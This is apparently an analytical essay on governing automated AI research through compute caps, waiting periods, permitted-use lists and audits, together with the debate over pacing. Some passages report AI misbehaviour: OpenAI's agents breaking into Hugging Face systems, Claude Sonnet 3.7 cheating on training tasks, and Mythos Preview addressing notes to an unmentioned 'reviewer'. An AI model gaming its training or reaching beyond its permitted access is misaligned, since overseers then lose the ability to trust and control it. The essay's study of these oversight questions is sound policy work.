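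Tadepalli offers another reason to limit all research computing. When AI helps researchers produce more ideas, a company has a strong incentive to buy more computing power to test them. Allowing for this, Tadepalli attributes less than half of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI itself, against METR's tentative 80%. Applied to METR's estimate that progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, that share implies a multiplier below

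1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.45.

Removing the AI help would then slow research by less than a third. A cap on inference alone would leave the extra computing power in place.

Diminishing returns also make cheating more rewarding. At an exponent of 0.4, a developer that secretly kept a tenth of its instances running during a full stop would keep 40% of the contribution of all its instances.

### Why would a fixed cap weaken?

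A cap limits how much computing power a developer uses, while the work it gets from that computing power keeps increasing. Better software runs the same model on fewer chips, and better models finish a task in fewer steps. If the work done per accelerator-hour rises tenfold a year, a cap at 10% of former use allows

0.1 × 10 = 1

times the former amount of work after one year. Much of the effect disappears sooner.

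| Months after the cap begins | Work allowed, compared with before | AI contribution, exponent 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 40% |
| 3 | 18% | 50% |
| 6 | 32% | 63% |
| 9 | 56% | 79% |
| 12 | 100% | 100% |

To keep the amount of work constant, officials would have to lower the cap by about 17.5% every month. After a year the cap would be at 1% of former use.

The tenfold rate is also illustrative, and the right rate for internal inference is uncertain. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security estimated that algorithmic efficiency in language models doubles every eight to nine months, which means it grows about 2.5 to 2.8 times a year. At that rate, a cap at 10% would take 27 to 30 months to lose its effect. But that estimate is old and concerns the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance, mainly in training. Inference efficiency can improve at a different rate.

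An auditor could measure the rate directly by giving the developer's best permitted model the same set of research tasks every month and recording how many accelerator-hours it needed. Changes in that number would reflect improvements in the chips, the software and the model together. The tasks would have to stay secret, or the developer could tune its models to do well on them.

The blog post *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* recommends caps that rise over time at an adjustable rate rather than a complete pause, because nobody knows exactly when a pause would be most useful. That is a good argument for flexibility, but if efficiency grows faster than the permitted work, the cap in accelerator-hours has to fall. If officials wanted to let the work double each year while efficiency rose tenfold, they would have to cut accelerator-hours each year to a fifth of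 the previous year's level. It would be better to write this adjustment into the rule at the start than to negotiate a new cut every month.

### Is a cap easier to enforce than a full stop?

A cap avoids one of the worst effects of a full stop, the loss of AI monitors and code reviewers. In Dean and Larsen's example, the share of computing power for safeguard classifiers, which check for misuse, rises from 4% to 11%. Research that does not improve capabilities rises by the same amount. Monitoring should have its own allowance. If it counted toward the cap, a developer could make room for more research by monitoring less. Dean and Larsen propose logging which work each monitoring job covers, so that auditors could notice a job labeled as monitoring that was not monitoring anything.

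But officials would have to measure use continuously, and a low cap leaves little room for error. In the earlier example, the developer's logged work took 150,000 accelerator-hours a day, so a cap at a tenth of that would allow 15,000. The developer's records left another 15,000 hours unexplained after subtracting idle time, so unlogged work could bring total use to twice the cap without anyone noticing.

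Zero use is a simpler rule than a cap. If inspectors find one machine running a halted model outside any exemption, they have found a violation, whereas under a cap they would first have to add up the use on every machine. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recommends starting with a temporary pause on improving frontier models, also because it is relatively simple to enforce. One version of that pause would require companies to use all their computing power for customer inference.

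The difference is smaller when a stop covers only one model. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Eli Lifland (2026) argues that nearly every restriction short of shutting off the chips requires a verified account of how companies use them. This includes delays on internal use, since a company could break the rule on unmonitored chips. A company could evade a halt on one model in the same way.

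A cap also requires someone to decide which work counts toward it. Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety, and they admit that they can't define the boundary precisely. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably could make it both safer and more useful for research. Under their rule, that project would compete with ordinary capabilities research for room under the cap.

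Their plan asks companies to publish a breakdown of their computing power, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor to check it. The company would also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classified as not improving capabilities. If 10% of the computing power in that category were mislabeled, the chance of picking at least one mislabeled project would be

1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 96%.

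If only 2% were mislabeled, the chance would fall to about 45%. The auditor would also have to recognize the mislabeling from the project's description, which may be difficult when the company wrote it.

Dean and Larsen believe stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. They are most worried about misclassified work and research run on computing power outside the company's accounts. They published the plan quickly and say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

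Moving computing power to safety could matter more than slowing capabilities research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its chips among capabilities research, safety research and customers. If the probability of a catastrophe is 75% at full speed, shifting chips from customers to safety research early on reduces it to 51%. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research lowered the probability by at most one more percentage point. These numbers depend on assumptions about how much the extra chips would improve safety. If the model is roughly right, a cap that moved most of the freed computing power to customers would forgo much of the possible safety benefit.

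A cap is a poor response when the model itself is dangerous. One instance with the wrong access can break into another company's systems, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, and stopping 90% of the other instances would not prevent that. A cap makes more sense when a government objects to the total amount of research.

### Could the developer limit what the model does?

A list of permitted uses could allow a model to monitor agents, review code and fix security flaws, but not design training methods. Stix and colleagues recommend internal usage policies that set out who may use a highly capable model and under what conditions, with different levels of access based on need. An internal team would enforce the policy, and a board would oversee decisions to start using a model.

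A list of permitted uses works better than a cap if a few uses cause most of the danger. It also does not weaken as chips improve. But the developer has to interpret each item, and a category such as "fixing bugs" could include most of the work on the next training run. A list of forbidden uses would be even easier to get around, because staff could do anything it left out. The safest arrangement would combine a short list of permitted uses with limits on the model's access and a cap on total internal inference.

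IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes first identifying which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and setting thresholds for them. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move chips and staff to other work, such as serving customers or building new applications. This would leave companies alone until there was evidence of danger, but it relies on someone noticing in time that a threshold has been crossed.

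Companies can also review a new model before wide internal use and give it to a few people first. Anthropic has taken small steps like these, holding a 24-hour review of Mythos Preview and later limiting staff use of an unnamed model. Stix and colleagues would require companies to test a model for scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend) before anyone used it internally.

Reviewing a model early disrupts less work than halting its use later, because few scripts and people depend on it yet. In February, for example, Anthropic discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after it noticed the model addressing notes to a "reviewer" that nobody had mentioned. The company then changed the training environments and resumed from an earlier snapshot. But a short review can miss faults. Anthropic noticed only late in training that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, tended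 to cheat on its training tasks. A limited rollout gives staff more time to find such problems, provided someone decides in advance what would stop it from expanding.

### How long should a new model wait?

In his November essay, Amodei proposes that a developer that trains a model with significantly greater capabilities should have to wait before using it to improve later models. The wait would initially last perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified government agency could lengthen it substantially. According to Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Amodei calls the wait a "control rod", after the rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

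As research accelerates, a wait slows it more, while a fixed cap slows it less. Suppose models improve steadily and researchers always have to use one that is 60 days old. If the multiplier doubles every two years, the older model reduces the pace of research by about 5.5%. If it doubles every 120 days, the reduction is 29%, and if it doubles every 30 days, 75%. The later figures are rough because the wait would also slow the doubling, but the rule would still become stricter without anyone changing it.

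Researchers have used the AI Futures Project's models to estimate how much time different measures would gain. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the effects of Amodei's proposals, including the 14-day wait that Anthropic plans to try. The table compares these estimates with Gould and Bostock's, and with Dean and Larsen's estimates for their cap.

| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay | Who estimated it |
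|---|---|---|---|
| 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 | Rapid self-accelerating progress | About a year | Dean and Larsen |
| Wait of 60–90 days | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| Wait of 60–90 days | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| Wait of 60 days | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| Wait of 14 days | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
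| Six-week delay in one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |

The estimates are for different milestones and come from closely related models, so their rough agreement is weak evidence. Lifland's figures for the 60–90 day wait are also based on the generous assumption that it applies to every small improvement. Under Amodei's wording, a developer could try to avoid the wait by making many small improvements, none of them "significantly greater" than the last.

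The gains are modest because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is usually only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock point out that Amodei wanted pacing to gain "an extra year or two", and in their model a 60-day wait would gain far less. The last row shows an even larger disagreement. Lotz quotes Amodei as calling Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay may have been substantial for Anthropic's position in the race, but the rest of its research continued.

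Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, favors blocking internal use over moving computing power away from research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026) rates caps on research computing power as about equally good or slightly better, and recommends combining the two measures if that is politically feasible. Combining them seems right, since a cap would slow research immediately and a wait before internal use would do more later, when the cap was weak.

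Amodei also wants governments to be able to block the internal use of a frontier model that poses an unacceptable risk to the public, through a defined administrative process. This power is closer to a halt order than the waiting period is. Companies would have to assess a new model's risks each time they began training it or using it internally, so officials would have some information before deciding. Lifland supports it but expects disputes over how to use it, because researchers still cannot measure these risks well.

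### Who wants to slow AI research, and who objects?

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter warning that automated research could advance beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing that research. Zvi Mowshowitz emphasizes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they did not ask for an immediate slowdown or recommend a cap.

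OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it. In an early count that Mowshowitz quotes, signatories made up about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said separately that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Amodei went further in September, calling in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for companies to slow the improvement of their models.

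Compute limits have support beyond the AI Futures Project. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, gives a cap on research computing as an example of pacing and argues that the United States could impose one without losing its lead. The country has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, which Parrack considers a more durable advantage than a research lead of a few months. But that advantage helps only if companies make good use of the chips they take from research.

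Some critics think the proposals are far too weak. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute said the letter understated the danger, and doubted that security measures or oversight could control a superintelligent system. Häggström (2026) calculates in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that a 14-day wait before each of six more generations of Claude would gain at most 84 days. Häggström wants Anthropic to stop regardless of what its competitors do. Lifland would also prefer a pause on AI research as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international agreement. Dean and Larsen themselves think the year gained from their cap would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that year to establish something more lasting.

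Other critics object that the idea is vague. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) writes that nobody knows what pacing means or how it would work, so supporters and opponents often argue about different policies. Leicht thinks a pause would be a blunder if developers later resumed in a worse position, but wants people to work out the details of pacing before policymakers adopt a flawed version. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, IFP finds good evidence that AI research is becoming more automated, but much less evidence about how far this will accelerate progress or how dangerous it will be. IFP still supports some preparation, partly because a public backlash could otherwise lead to cruder measures, such as broad bans on new data centres.

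Amodei acknowledges in the September essay that Anthropic's support for regulation has also led to accusations of "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. The concern is reasonable for the mandatory tests and audits that he proposed in November, which a large company can afford more easily than a small one. It is less convincing for the waiting period, which would mostly restrict the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic.
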